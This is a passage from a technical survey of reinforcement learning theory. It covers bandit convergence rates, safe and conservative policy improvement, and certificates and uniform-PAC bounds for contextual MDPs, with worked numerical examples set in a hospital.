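A learner could also choose the arm that looks best most of the time and a random arm with some probability p. Its policy is then a probability distribution over arms, and its gap is the average over that distribution. Exploration adds about p to the gap. After t rounds, the learner has made about pt random pulls, so its estimates are off by about 1/√(pt). The two errors are equal when p is t^(−1/3), so the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3).

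"Soft elimination" does better by making the probability of playing an arm depend on how bad the arm looks. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that updates its probabilities after 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. An arm that looks worse than the best by g gets a probability of roughly γ/g, so it adds about γ to the average gap, however large g is. With γ of order 1/√(Kt), the K arms together add about √(K/t), which is the best possible rate in t.

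This limits the average gap over the random choice of arm, so a particular patient may still receive a very bad arm. Hard elimination limits the gap of the arm each patient receives.

Zhan, Han and Zhang (2025), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, prove that for another randomised algorithm the expected gap falls like 1/t. This doesn't contradict the lower limit of 1/√t, because their bound also depends on the gaps in the task and includes the smallest gap to the power of −8. For two arms with a gap of 1/4, the known factors multiply to about 7.7 million, so even if the unspecified constant is 1, the bound is uninformative for the first 30 million rounds.

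Guarantees for every round are harder to achieve when two learners play against each other, because they can only find out how good a pair of strategies is by trying other pairs, which may be much worse. *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that if the players can't see each other's moves, the expected gap can't shrink faster than t^(−1/3) in every game with two moves per player. Hait and colleagues show that seeing the moves restores the rate of 1/√t.

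### The cost of listing every policy

For finite Markov decision processes, Liu and colleagues apply elimination to whole policies. Their algorithm works in phases. In each phase it explores using only the policies still on its list, choosing those that lead to states and actions it has little data on. It then estimates the return of every policy on the list and removes those that are clearly worse than the best. The resulting limit on the gap is of order

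√(S³AH⁵ / t) × ln(tSAH/δ).

This algorithm's weakness is that the list initially contains every deterministic policy. The task with 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps has 3¹⁰⁰ of them, so no computer could run the algorithm. Dynamic programming finds the best policy without such a list, but it doesn't identify all the policies that remain plausible.

The data requirement is less extreme because one episode provides information about many policies at once. The bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies, which is about 110 for 3¹⁰⁰ policies. Still, ignoring logarithmic factors, the formula gives a gap of 0.1 only after 30 billion episodes, compared with about 3 million for the best possible PAC algorithm. Liu and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm to future work and suggest eliminating actions instead of policies.

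### Small steps from the current policy

A hospital that already has an acceptable treatment rule may care more about not making it worse than about how far it is from the best one. Conservative policy iteration, from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, changes a policy in small steps, each of which should improve it. If π is the current policy and π′ is a proposed replacement, the next policy is the mixture

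π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

The step size α depends on the policy advantage A, which is how much better the actions of π′ are than those of π, averaged over the states that π visits. Switching to π′ completely can lower performance even if A is positive, because π′ may lead to states that π rarely visits and choose bad actions there. A small α keeps the agent mostly in states that π visits often.

If rewards lie between 0 and R and values are on the same scale, the step size

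α = (1 − γ)A / (4R)

guarantees an improvement of at least A²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.2, α is 0.005. The agent then takes an action from the new policy about once in 200 steps, and its performance improves by at least 0.005.

The algorithm estimates A before every step and stops when the estimate is too small. If it can find good proposals to accuracy ε, it stops after at most 72R²/ε² proposals, or 7,200 for R = 1 and ε = 0.1.

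These improvements apply to episodes that begin in states chosen by the programmer, spread widely enough for the agent to learn about rare situations. Performance from the normal starting state can still fall. The method is also slow. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) found in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that, in a 16-cell grid, the method would need more than the roughly 1,400 episodes in their plots to make a single change with the required confidence.

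PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, derive from conservative policy iteration, but its guarantee often fails with the neural networks they use. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) proposes variants whose value estimates never decrease and never exceed the true values. A policy can still get worse from one update to the next, but its value can't fall below the latest estimate. However, the proof requires calculations with the true transition probabilities. Tests on simulated robots had to rely on samples, and the estimates were often, but not always, below the observed returns.

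### A test before each change

High-confidence policy improvement checks a proposed policy before anyone uses it. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the available episodes to choose one candidate and the rest to test it. The separation matters because a candidate chosen for looking good in some data will probably look good again in the same data.

The test compares a lower confidence bound with a minimum performance ρ₋, such as the estimated return of the current policy. In the simplest version, the program deploys the candidate if

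X̄ − t × s/√n ≥ ρ₋,

where X̄ is the candidate's estimated return, s is the standard deviation of the individual estimates and n is the number of test episodes. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.65 for large n and δ = 0.05.

Suppose the current treatment rule has a return of 0.60, and the candidate has an estimated return of 0.66 with s = 0.5. With 100 test episodes, the lower bound is 0.577, so the hospital keeps its current rule. With 400 episodes and the same estimates, it is 0.619, and the hospital can switch.

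The test episodes come from the old policy, so the program must reweight them. If the new policy prescribes a drug twice as often as the old one, a visit at which the patient received that drug counts double. An episode with ten such visits has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that the amount of data needed can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps.

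The t-test also assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues give a stricter test without this assumption. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must build momentum to climb a hill, the stricter test led to an improvement after 900 episodes. A less strict test based on resampling needed as few as 50. All versions wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time in this task, well below the allowed 5%.

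The risk of approving a bad policy accumulates if an operator repeats the test. The original paper limits the probability of approving at least one bad policy in k tests to 2δ, which *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects to kδ. For twenty tests at δ = 0.05, the corrected limit is 1, so there is no guarantee. Keeping the overall risk at 5% across twenty tests requires δ = 0.0025 per test. If the minimum ρ₋ stays at the return of the original policy, a later policy can pass the test despite being worse than the one it replaces.

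More recent methods test the difference between the candidate and the baseline directly. In simulations, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) compared such a test with two versions of high-confidence policy improvement and with choosing the policy with the highest estimated value. Choosing by estimated value did best with 500 samples or fewer. With 1,000 or more, the direct test found real improvements most often.

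*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that generate N answers and return the one with the highest score. The baseline is a single answer. The program chooses a larger N only if a lower bound on the improvement is positive. This bound has to hold for all candidate values of N at once, because the same data are used to compute it and to choose N. The guarantee of no harm is exact only as the amount of data grows without limit.

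### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues constrain the policy during training instead of testing it afterwards. Their method, baseline bootstrapping, learns from a fixed set of past episodes. Where the data contain too few examples of an action in a state, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline did.

For example, suppose doctors have given patients with some condition drug A 50% of the time, drug B 30% and drug C 20%, and there are too few records on C to estimate its value reliably. The new policy still gives C to 20% of these patients, and gives the other 80% whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value. Drug C may be harmful, but the new policy uses it no more than the doctors did.

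The method is pessimistic where an optimistic learner would explore. With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline, and the error grows only linearly with the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). But the theory requires a lot of data. With 10 states, 3 actions, values of at most 1, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an allowed loss of 0.1, the formula requires about 1.1 million examples of an action before the policy may depart from the baseline.

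Laroche and colleagues treat the required number as a setting that users can lower. They also tried a variant that can use a poorly known action less often than the baseline does, but not more often. This variant has no guarantee, but it was even safer in their experiments.

### An exploration budget

A learner that collects its own data can't stay with the baseline all the time. *Conservative Bandits* (2016) lets it explore as long as its total expected reward stays above a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned. If μ₀ is the baseline's return and α is the share that the operator is willing to lose, the condition is

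ρ(π₁) + … + ρ(π_t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t for every t.

If the sure arm is the baseline and α is 0.1, each pull of the sure arm earns 0.5, of which 0.45 is required, so it adds 0.05 to the budget. The learner starts with no data on the risky arm and must allow for a return of 0, which would use 0.45 of the budget, so it needs nine pulls of the sure arm before its first experiment. As data come in, the lower end of the risky arm's interval rises and experiments use less of the budget. Once the lower end exceeds 0.45, experiments add to the budget.

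With the intervals from the elimination example, the learner needs roughly 95 baseline pulls in total before the budget stops restricting it. If α is 0.05, it needs about 210. This fits the general result in *Conservative Bandits* that the extra regret is proportional to 1/(αμ₀). In the experiments of *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), an ordinary optimistic algorithm violated the condition, while the conservative algorithms satisfied it but had higher regret.

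The budget protects the total reward, but it may not protect the patient being treated now. After 1,000 baseline episodes, a learner with α = 0.1 has a budget of 50 units of reward. It could then run 111 episodes in a row with no reward without breaking the condition. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore requires the policy's expected reward to be close to the baseline's in every episode. In the bandit, a learner could meet such a requirement by pulling the unknown arm with probability 0.1 and the sure arm otherwise. Its expected reward would then be at least 0.45, even if the unknown arm gave no reward.

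*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that in tasks without episodes, exploration may leave the agent in a very different state from the one the baseline policy would have reached. Returning to the baseline may not bring in extra reward immediately, so an agent can't guarantee that it will never fall behind the baseline at all.

### Distance from the best policy or protection from decline

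If the sure arm is the baseline, a learner that pulls it forever satisfies every baseline guarantee, even though its gap is 1/4 in every episode. A uniform last-iterate guarantee rules out this learner, because its bound on the gap eventually falls below 1/4.

The baseline offers more protection at the start, when the limit on the gap is too large to exclude anything. Suppose one of the two arms is a treatment that never works. Elimination would still give it to about 46 patients before the data ruled it out, half of all those treated by then. A learner with a budget and α = 0.1 would have to give nine baseline treatments for each of these trials. The harm to those 46 patients would be the same, but they would make up only a tenth of the total, and doctors would have more time to notice that the treatment was failing.

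Both approaches slow learning. Elimination keeps pulling every plausible arm equally often, even when one already looks much better, so it pulls the sure arm 569 times in the example, while UBEV never needs more than 158 pulls. Baseline methods hold back the policies that the learner knows least about. An exploration budget only delays these experiments, and an acceptance test can approve a good candidate once there is enough data. But baseline bootstrapping on a fixed dataset gets no new data, so if the doctors never prescribed a drug, the new policy won't either, even if it is the best treatment.

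## Why the guarantee breaks when contexts change between episodes

All the guarantees so far compare policies on a task that stays the same from episode to episode. In a hospital, the task changes with every patient. The best drug for a 30-year-old may be the worst one for an 80-year-old, so a policy can have a small optimality gap in one episode and a large one in the next.

### Tasks that depend on a context

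*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines a model for such problems. The model consists of a set of contexts, a set of states, a set of actions and a function M that maps each context c to an ordinary Markov decision process M(c). These processes share the same states and actions, but each has its own transition probabilities and rewards.

One example is the sugar level of diabetes patients, which depends on age and gender. A programmer could make age part of the state instead. But a patient's age group doesn't change during an episode, so the enlarged model would split into unconnected tasks, one for each group.

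Hallak and colleagues mostly study contexts that the agent can't see. The agent then has to work out the context from what happens during the episode, and it loses some reward each time before it succeeds, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, assume instead that the agent sees the context at the start, as a doctor sees a patient's history. The agent observes the context, chooses a policy and runs the episode. Contexts can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. (The similar term in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) refers to a different model, in which the agent sees a new context at every step.)

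Both the best return and the return of a given policy now depend on the episode. The optimality gap becomes

Δ_k = ρ*_k − ρ_k(π_k),

where ρ_k(π) is the return of policy π in the context of episode k, and ρ*_k is the best return in that context.

### Where the argument fails

A program that keeps the policy with the smallest optimality certificate relies on that policy's gap staying the same from one episode to the next. When the context changes, the certificate still bounds the gap in its own episode, but the same policy can have a very different gap in the next one.

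Dann and colleagues therefore state that certificates make a learner interruptible when there is no context. (A later sentence in their paper repeats the claim without this condition, which could mislead a reader.)

Two contexts and two actions are enough to show the problem. Each episode is a single step with these rewards:

| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 |

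Suppose the first 10,000 patients all have context A. The learner settles on action 1, and its certificates fall to about 0.04. Someone then stops the program and keeps the policy "take action 1". If the next patient has context B, the policy's gap is 1, the largest possible. Waiting for a smaller certificate would not have helped, because the gap in context B can be 1 even when the certificate in context A is 0.

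One cause of this failure is that the stored policy does not depend on the context. A program given all four rewards would have the same problem if it had to use one action for everybody. The remedy is to store a rule that takes the context as an input, here "action 1 for A and action 2 for B", which has no gap in either context.

Even a rule that reads the context can fail if the learner has no data on a new context. After 10,000 patients with context A, the program can only guess what to do for the first patient with context B. Tossing a coin gives an expected gap of 1/2. No way of choosing among past policies can supply the missing information, because it isn't in the data.

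It might seem reasonable to assume that similar patients respond similarly. Modi and colleagues analyse this assumption and show that it is not enough when contexts contain many measurements. They construct a family of tasks whose contexts lie just far enough apart that experience in one is useless in the others. Any algorithm with a PAC guarantee must then, on average, have at least on the order of

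N × SA/ε²

episodes with a gap above ε, where N is the number of groups of similar contexts needed to cover all patients. This number grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If a program has to distinguish ten levels of each measurement, two measurements give 100 groups and ten give 10 billion.

### Linear contexts

A stronger assumption lets the learner carry over what it has learned from some patients to very different ones. In the linear model of Modi and colleagues, every patient is a mixture of d typical patterns of response. The context lists the weights c₁ to c_d, which are at least 0 and sum to 1. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is

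c₁ p₁(s′ | s, a) + … + c_d p_d(s′ | s, a),

and the rewards are mixtures of the same kind. The agent sees the weights but has to learn the patterns.

Suppose there are two patterns. Patients with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 recover with a drug 65% of the time, and patients with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 recover 45% of the time. The only recovery rates that fit are 80% for the first pattern and 30% for the second. The program can therefore predict a rate of 80% for a patient who matches the first pattern entirely, even if it has never treated such a patient. With plenty of data, split equally between the two groups, its interval for this patient is only about 1.9 times as wide as for the patients it has seen.

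If all past patients had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, many pairs of patterns would fit the data. The program could still predict well for new patients with those weights, but not for patients with different ones.

These predictions can be wrong if the linear assumption is false. Suppose patients who match the first pattern actually recover 50% of the time. More data from the two mixed groups will still narrow the interval around 80%, so a small certificate for such a patient would be wrong. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm's success depends on the model being valid.

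### Certificates for linear contexts

Dann and colleagues' algorithm for this setting is called ORLC-SI, where SI stands for "side information", another name for context. It uses a slightly more general linear model, in which the context can be any list of numbers of limited size and the rewards can depend on different features from the transitions. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It observes the context x.
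2. For each state and action, it fits a linear formula for the reward and another for the probability of each next state. It does this by least squares, using all past visits to that state in which it took that action.
3. It puts x into these formulas to get a model of the task for this patient, and limits each estimate to the range from 0 to 1.
4. It calculates upper and lower values, and from them its policy and certificates, in the same way as ORLC.

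The main difference from ORLC is in the intervals. The estimated reward of an action has a margin of

[√(λd) + √(½ ln(S(SA + A + H)/δ) + ¼ ln(det N/λᵈ))] × √(xᵀN⁻¹x)

on either side. N is a matrix that sums up the contexts in which the agent has taken this action in this state, d is the number of features in the context, and λ is a positive constant that keeps the calculation stable when there are few data. The factor √(xᵀN⁻¹x) measures how unfamiliar the context is for this action. The determinant, det N, grows with the total amount of data on the action, so the bracket grows slowly over time.

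In the two-context example, we can write A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1). The last factor is then 1/√(λ + n), where n is the number of times the agent has taken the action in the same context. The table assumes that λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, and that the agent has taken action 1 in 10,000 episodes with context A.

| Context of next patient | Unfamiliarity for action 1 | Margin | Optimality certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
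| A | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.04 |
| B | 1 | 3.56 | 1 |

The certificate for context B is correctly the largest possible, because the learner has no information about B. The stored policy from the earlier example was dangerous because its small certificate came from an episode with context A. A new certificate calculated for the patient with context B would have given a warning.

For transitions, ORLC-SI multiplies a similar margin by the sum of the upper values of all states. If there are ten possible next states and each is worth 5, the multiplier is 50, even though it makes no difference which state follows. ORLC uses the standard deviation of the values instead, which is 0 here. Dann and colleagues leave open whether lower bounds could tighten the intervals for linear contexts as they do in ORLC.

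### The cumulative bound

ORLC-SI has a cumulative IPOC bound, which limits the sum of its certificates after T episodes to the order of

(d_r + d_p) × √(S³AH⁴T),

leaving out λ and logarithmic factors. Here d_r and d_p are the numbers of features that affect the rewards and the transitions. The bound holds for any order of contexts. An adversary can present an unfamiliar context, but the data from that episode make it more familiar, and with a limited number of features there are only so many ways for a context to be new.

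The guarantee is much weaker than ORLC's. With 10 states, 3 actions, 10 steps and 10 features in all, the formula limits the average certificate to 10, the largest possible gap, only after 30 million episodes, and to 0.1 only after 300 billion. Even if the context never changes, the leading term is SH times as large as in ORLC's bound, or 100 times in this example. *No-regret Exploration in Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Modi and Tewari, 2019) later gave an algorithm for the linear case whose regret bound is smaller by a factor of √S. The method also covers some non-linear models, but it doesn't output certificates.

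The average certificate can also be small while the certificate for a rare context is still large. In the two-context example, the certificate for context B falls below 0.2 only after the agent has treated about 315 patients with that context. If one patient in 10,000 has context B, this takes more than 3 million episodes. The average certificate is very small by then because nearly all patients have context A.

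### Human intervention

Each certificate remains valid for its own episode, and the agent announces it after seeing the context but before acting, so a clinic can still set a threshold and call a doctor whenever a certificate exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.2, the program in the example would treat patients with context A and leave those with context B to the doctor. Modi and Tewari suggest the same division, with a learning program handling common types of patient and experts taking the difficult and rare cases.

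The intervals in ORLC-SI cover the unknown parameters of the model, so they hold for every possible context at once. When learning stops, an operator should therefore keep the program's data and estimates instead of a single policy, so that the program can still calculate a valid certificate for each new patient. But the program gains no further data, so a context that was unfamiliar when learning stopped will always have a large certificate.

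### Large certificates that never stop

Dann and colleagues prove that ORLC-SI can output large certificates infinitely often, even after the learner has seen every context many times. This can happen with only two contexts that alternate forever.

Their example is a bandit with two actions. Each context is a pair of numbers. The reward of action 1 is the first number and the reward of action 2 is the second, but the agent doesn't know this. The proof works for any gap below 1. With a gap of 0.6, the contexts are

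A = (0.8, 0.2) and B = (0.2, 0.8),

so action 1 is better in context A and action 2 is better in context B.

Suppose the agent made only a limited number of mistakes. From some episode onwards, it would then always take action 1 in context A and action 2 in context B. Consider what happens to its estimate for action 2 in context A:

- All new data on action 2 come from context B. They determine one mixture of the action's two unknown parameters very precisely, but context A needs a different mixture. The unfamiliarity of context A for action 2 therefore stops falling and stays above a fixed positive number.
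- Each new episode with context B increases det N for action 2. The logarithm in the bracket grows without limit, and so does the margin for action 2 in context A.
- The upper value of action 2 in context A eventually reaches its maximum of 1. Meanwhile, the upper value of action 1 in that context approaches its true reward of 0.8, because the agent keeps collecting relevant data on it.

Eventually, action 2 has the higher upper value in context A, and the agent takes it. This contradicts the assumption that the mistakes had ended. Every mistake has a gap of 0.6, and the certificates are always valid because the rewards in this example contain no noise. The agent must therefore output a certificate of at least 0.6 infinitely often.

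The mistakes do become very rare. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the agent has taken the wrong action in context A about 41 times after a million episodes, 49 times after a billion and 57 times after a trillion. Modi and Tewari prove a similar result for their algorithm, where the number of episodes with a gap above ε grows at most like the cube of the logarithm of the total number of episodes, ignoring smaller factors.

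The guarantee breaks for a reason similar to UCB1's growing bonus, except that in ORLC-SI an action's bonus in one context increases when the agent takes the same action in another context. Dann and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that some intervals are valid for every sample size but too loose for a uniform-PAC bound.

The negative result applies to this algorithm, not to the problem. An agent that treated A and B as two separate tasks and ran ORLC on each would, with high probability, output only a limited number of large certificates. Hallak and colleagues point out that an agent can always learn a separate model for each context when the contexts are visible and few. For linear bandits with many contexts, *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives an algorithm that avoids the growing term.

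The example also shows why a clinic can't replace certificates with a check of whether a patient's context is familiar. After a million episodes, the agent has seen context A half a million times, yet it still occasionally tries the wrong action there. A familiarity check would miss such an episode, but its certificate would be about 0.8. Dann and colleagues make the same point with a 100-armed bandit, which has no context.

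### Two simulations

Dann and colleagues tested whether ORLC-SI's certificates can detect a sudden change in the kinds of context that arrive. They give the example of a call centre that suddenly receives many calls about a regional power cut. Their simulated task had 10 states, 40 actions and 5 steps, and its rewards depended on a context with ten features. In the first 2 million episodes, four of the features together made up about 1% of the context on average. In the next 2 million, all ten were equally common, so the same four made up 40%.

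The optimality gap and the certificates both jumped after the change, and their correlation over the whole run was 0.94. The theoretical bound would have been useless here. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it limits the average certificate after 4 million episodes to about 27, but no gap in this task can exceed 5. The simulation therefore shows that certificates can be informative long before the theorem guarantees it.

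The test conditions favoured the algorithm, however. The simulator generated rewards from the linear model that the algorithm assumes, so the certificates could not be wrong because the model fitted poorly, as they might be with real patients. The transition probabilities were the same in every context, so the learner never had to predict how a new type of patient would move between states. Nobody took over when a certificate was large, so the learner could collect data on unfamiliar contexts immediately.

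A correlation also doesn't measure how close the certificates are to the gaps. If every certificate were ten times the gap, the correlation would be 1, but a user with a fixed threshold would get far too many warnings.

The other simulation gives some idea of how often this happens. It ran a contextual bandit with 40 actions and ten features, some of them rare, for 8 million episodes. The context and policy changed only once every 1,000 episodes to save computing time, so the run contained about 8,000 separate decisions. The correlation between certificates and gaps was 0.88.

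Dann and colleagues then considered a user who wants to step in whenever the policy is more than 0.2 below the best possible return. Among the cases with a certificate above 0.2, the true gap was also above 0.2 in just over 42%, and the rest were false alarms. While the certificates are valid, no gap above 0.2 goes unflagged. False alarms cost some revenue for a company that lowers its price after each warning, and they take up doctors' time in a clinic. The proportion of false alarms could be quite different with real patients, since it depends on how often rare contexts occur and how much data the program already has on them.

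## What can still be guaranteed when contexts change

A certificate covers only the patient for whom the program computed it. Any guarantee about future patients needs a further assumption, either about which contexts will arrive or about how the task depends on them.

### Contexts from one distribution

Suppose every patient comes independently from the same population. A learner can then guarantee that a rule that reads the context does well on average over that population. The simplest case is the contextual bandit, in which an episode consists of one context x and one action a. If r(x, a) is the expected reward, the average gap of a rule π is

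E[max r(x, a) − r(x, π(x))],

with the maximum over actions and the average over contexts.

Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026), in *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, study rewards that are linear in d known features. After T observations, the standard efficient algorithms return a rule whose average gap is, with high probability, at most of order

√(dβ/T),

where β is at most about d. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. With ten features, it gives an average gap of about 0.1 after 10,000 patients and 0.01 after a million, leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound applies to the rule that the hospital keeps at the end, so it covers a planned stop.

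In longer tasks, the number of episodes a learner needs depends on what the context can change. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, analyse tasks in which the context determines which actions are allowed, such as when a robot arm has lost the use of a joint. Rewards and transitions are the same in every episode, so all episodes contribute to one model. The learner needs about SAH³/ε² episodes for an average gap of ε, which is the best possible rate even without contexts.

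Chen and Zhang derive this from a regret bound. When contexts are independent, each rule's gap on the patient it is applied to is an unbiased estimate of its average gap. A rule chosen at random from all past rules therefore has an expected gap of R(T)/T, as it does without contexts.

*Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* covers tasks in which the agent sees a new context at every step. Its algorithm, OLIVE, has a polynomial PAC bound for tasks with low Bellman rank, a measure of complexity that can be small even when there are very many contexts.

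A program that learns from old records has an additional problem, because its only information about the population comes from the patients in those records. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the resulting error into two parts. One comes from limited data within each context. The other shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of contexts in the records, so more data on the same patients would not reduce it.

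### What an average can hide

The average gap can be small even when the gap in a small group is very large. In the table, we assume that rewards are between 0 and 1 and that the average gap over all patients is 0.01.

| Group's share of patients | Largest possible average gap in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.5 |
| 1% or less | 1 |

To limit the gap to 0.1 in a group that makes up 1% of patients, the average gap across all patients would have to fall to 0.001. Since the number of episodes grows like 1/ε², this takes 10,000 times as much data as an overall average of 0.1. *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) finds the same dependence in a bound for separate subgroups. A program that learned about the group only from its members would need 100 times as many patients, because only one patient in 100 belongs to the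 group.

Brunskill and colleagues give an example in which the average is particularly misleading. With ten features, their task has ten contexts. One occurs 91% of the time, and every action there earns 0. Each of the other nine occurs 1% of the time and has one action that earns 1, while the rest earn 0. A rule that chooses wrongly in all nine has an average gap of only 0.09, yet it fails every patient for whom the choice matters. After 100 patients, a learner that takes patients as they arrive has not encountered about three of the nine rare contexts.

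Their remedy is to recruit patients with rare contexts on purpose, as a clinical trial can. In this example, recruitment improves the bound on the average gap by a factor of √d. The team also tested the method on records of 5,650 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between people. The method often needed 5,000 fewer observations than other methods to reach a similar error rate. But it still minimises the average over the population, so it is unlikely to recruit many patients from a group too small to affect that average.

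### Guarantees for each group or each patient

*A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) studies multi-group learning, which requires a learner to be accurate on every group in a list. *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (2024) points out that the groups may overlap, which rules out using a separate learner for each one. For example, an 80-year-old woman belongs to both "women" and "over 70", and the learners for those two groups could recommend different drugs for her.

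*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) describes a solution based on "sleeping experts". Each expert is a prediction rule that is active only for patients in certain groups, and the program combines the advice of the active experts. If the program has low regret against each expert over the rounds when that expert was active, it also does well on each group. This work mainly concerns prediction problems, where the learner finds out the right answer after each case, but a treatment program gets feedback only on the drug it gave. Someone also has to list the groups in advance, and the list may omit a group that the program treats badly.

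*Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each context. Its model has a new independent context at every step, as in Tetris, where the board is the state and the next piece is the context. For any board and piece, the program finds a policy with a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples does not depend on how many contexts exist. Since future pieces are random, the program only has to learn the average value of each board and combine it with the piece it sees.

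This efficiency requires a simulator. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the program needs extra samples for the present context before it acts, of order

A/((1 − γ)³ε²),

where A is the number of actions and γ the discount factor. With 3 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, on a scale where values reach 10, that is about 3,000 simulated transitions per decision. A hospital can't try a drug on a patient thousands of times first. A patient's history also stays the same throughout treatment, so the model would not fit even with a good simulator.

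### Linear rewards and any order of contexts

If patients can arrive in any order, there is no fixed population to average over. A learner can still limit its total number of mistakes if rewards are linear in known features. ORLC-SI, the algorithm that outputs certificates for linear contexts, can't do this because its bonuses keep growing. He, Zhou and Gu solve the problem in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* with UPAC-OFUL, an algorithm that sorts past rounds into levels by how uncertain they were.

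Each available action has a list of d features, x, which can combine information about the patient and the drug. In each round, UPAC-OFUL does the following:

1. For each level l, it fits a linear formula to the rounds in that level alone. It calculates an optimistic estimate for every action, which is the fitted reward plus β_l u_l(x). Here u_l(x) measures how unfamiliar the features are, given the data in that level.
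2. It scores each action by the lowest of these optimistic estimates and takes the action with the highest score.
3. It adds the round to the first level where u_l(x) is above 2^(−l), opening a new level if necessary.

The factor β_l is 6√(dl ln(dl/δ)), which depends on the level but not on time. With high probability, every level gives a valid upper bound on the reward, so the lowest of these bounds is also valid.

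A round enters level l only if its features are fairly unfamiliar there, and it then makes similar features more familiar. After about dl4^l rounds have entered, no other round has features unfamiliar enough to enter. The level's data then stop changing, so later rounds can't increase its bonuses, whereas in ORLC-SI they can.

The bound on mistakes follows from the same rule. A round that ends up in level l was too familiar for level l − 1, so its uncertainty there was at most 2^(−(l−1)). Its gap is therefore at most about

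2β_{l−1} / 2^(l−1).

This can exceed ε only if 2^l is below roughly √d/ε, ignoring logarithms. The levels that meet this condition hold at most about d × 4^l, or d × d/ε², rounds in all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of rounds with a gap above ε is therefore of order

d²/ε²

for every ε at once, so UPAC-OFUL is uniform-PAC. For ten features and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 before constants and logarithms.

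A finite number of mistakes can still be large. In the example with two alternating contexts, ORLC-SI never stops making mistakes, but it has made only 57 in context A after a trillion episodes. By a rough calculation with the published bonuses, UPAC-OFUL would make tens of thousands of mistakes in that context before it stopped making them.

FLUTE, from the same paper, extends the method to tasks with several steps. It assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features of the state and action. The starting state can differ between episodes, so a context can enter as a part of the state that never changes. FLUTE works backwards from the last step, like other optimistic algorithms, but keeps separate levels for each step and again uses the lowest optimistic estimates. The number of episodes with a gap above ε is of order

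d³H⁵/ε².

The formula does not include the number of states, which matters when there are too many to count separately. But for ten features, ten steps and ε = 0.1, it gives 10 billion episodes.

*Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) extends the approach to non-linear models. The eluder dimension, d_E, is roughly the length of the longest list of inputs in which each input's value is still uncertain after the learner knows the values of all the earlier ones. The bound is of order d_K d_E/ε² for bandits and H³d_K d_E/ε² for a class of longer tasks, where d_K measures the size of the family of possible models. With linear rewards, d_K and d_E are both about d, so the bandit bound is again of order d²/ε².

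Like other uniform-PAC bounds, these guarantee nothing about the policy the learner has when it is stopped, because the mistakes can come late. If the first million patients differ in only nine of ten features, the learner may make most of its mistakes later, when the tenth feature starts to vary.

When contexts can arrive in any order, no learner can guarantee a gap that shrinks with time, because a context it has no data on may appear in any episode, however late.

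### Similar contexts with similar dynamics

Modi and colleagues instead assume that rewards and transition probabilities change only slowly with the context. Their algorithm, Cover-Rmax, covers the space of contexts with small balls and treats all contexts in the same ball as if they were identical. Within a ball, it assumes that actions with too little data earn the highest possible reward, so the agent tries them.

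The balls must be small enough that differences within them hardly affect the return. If transition probabilities change by at most L_p per unit of distance between contexts, and rewards by at most L_r, the radius is the smaller of

ε/(8HL_p) and ε/(8L_r).

The table assumes ten steps, L_p = L_r = 1 and measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two patients is their largest difference on any single measurement, and ε is a fraction of the largest possible return.

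| Measurements | Balls for ε = 0.2 | Balls for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 3 | 8 million | 64 million |
| 5 | 320 billion | 10 trillion |

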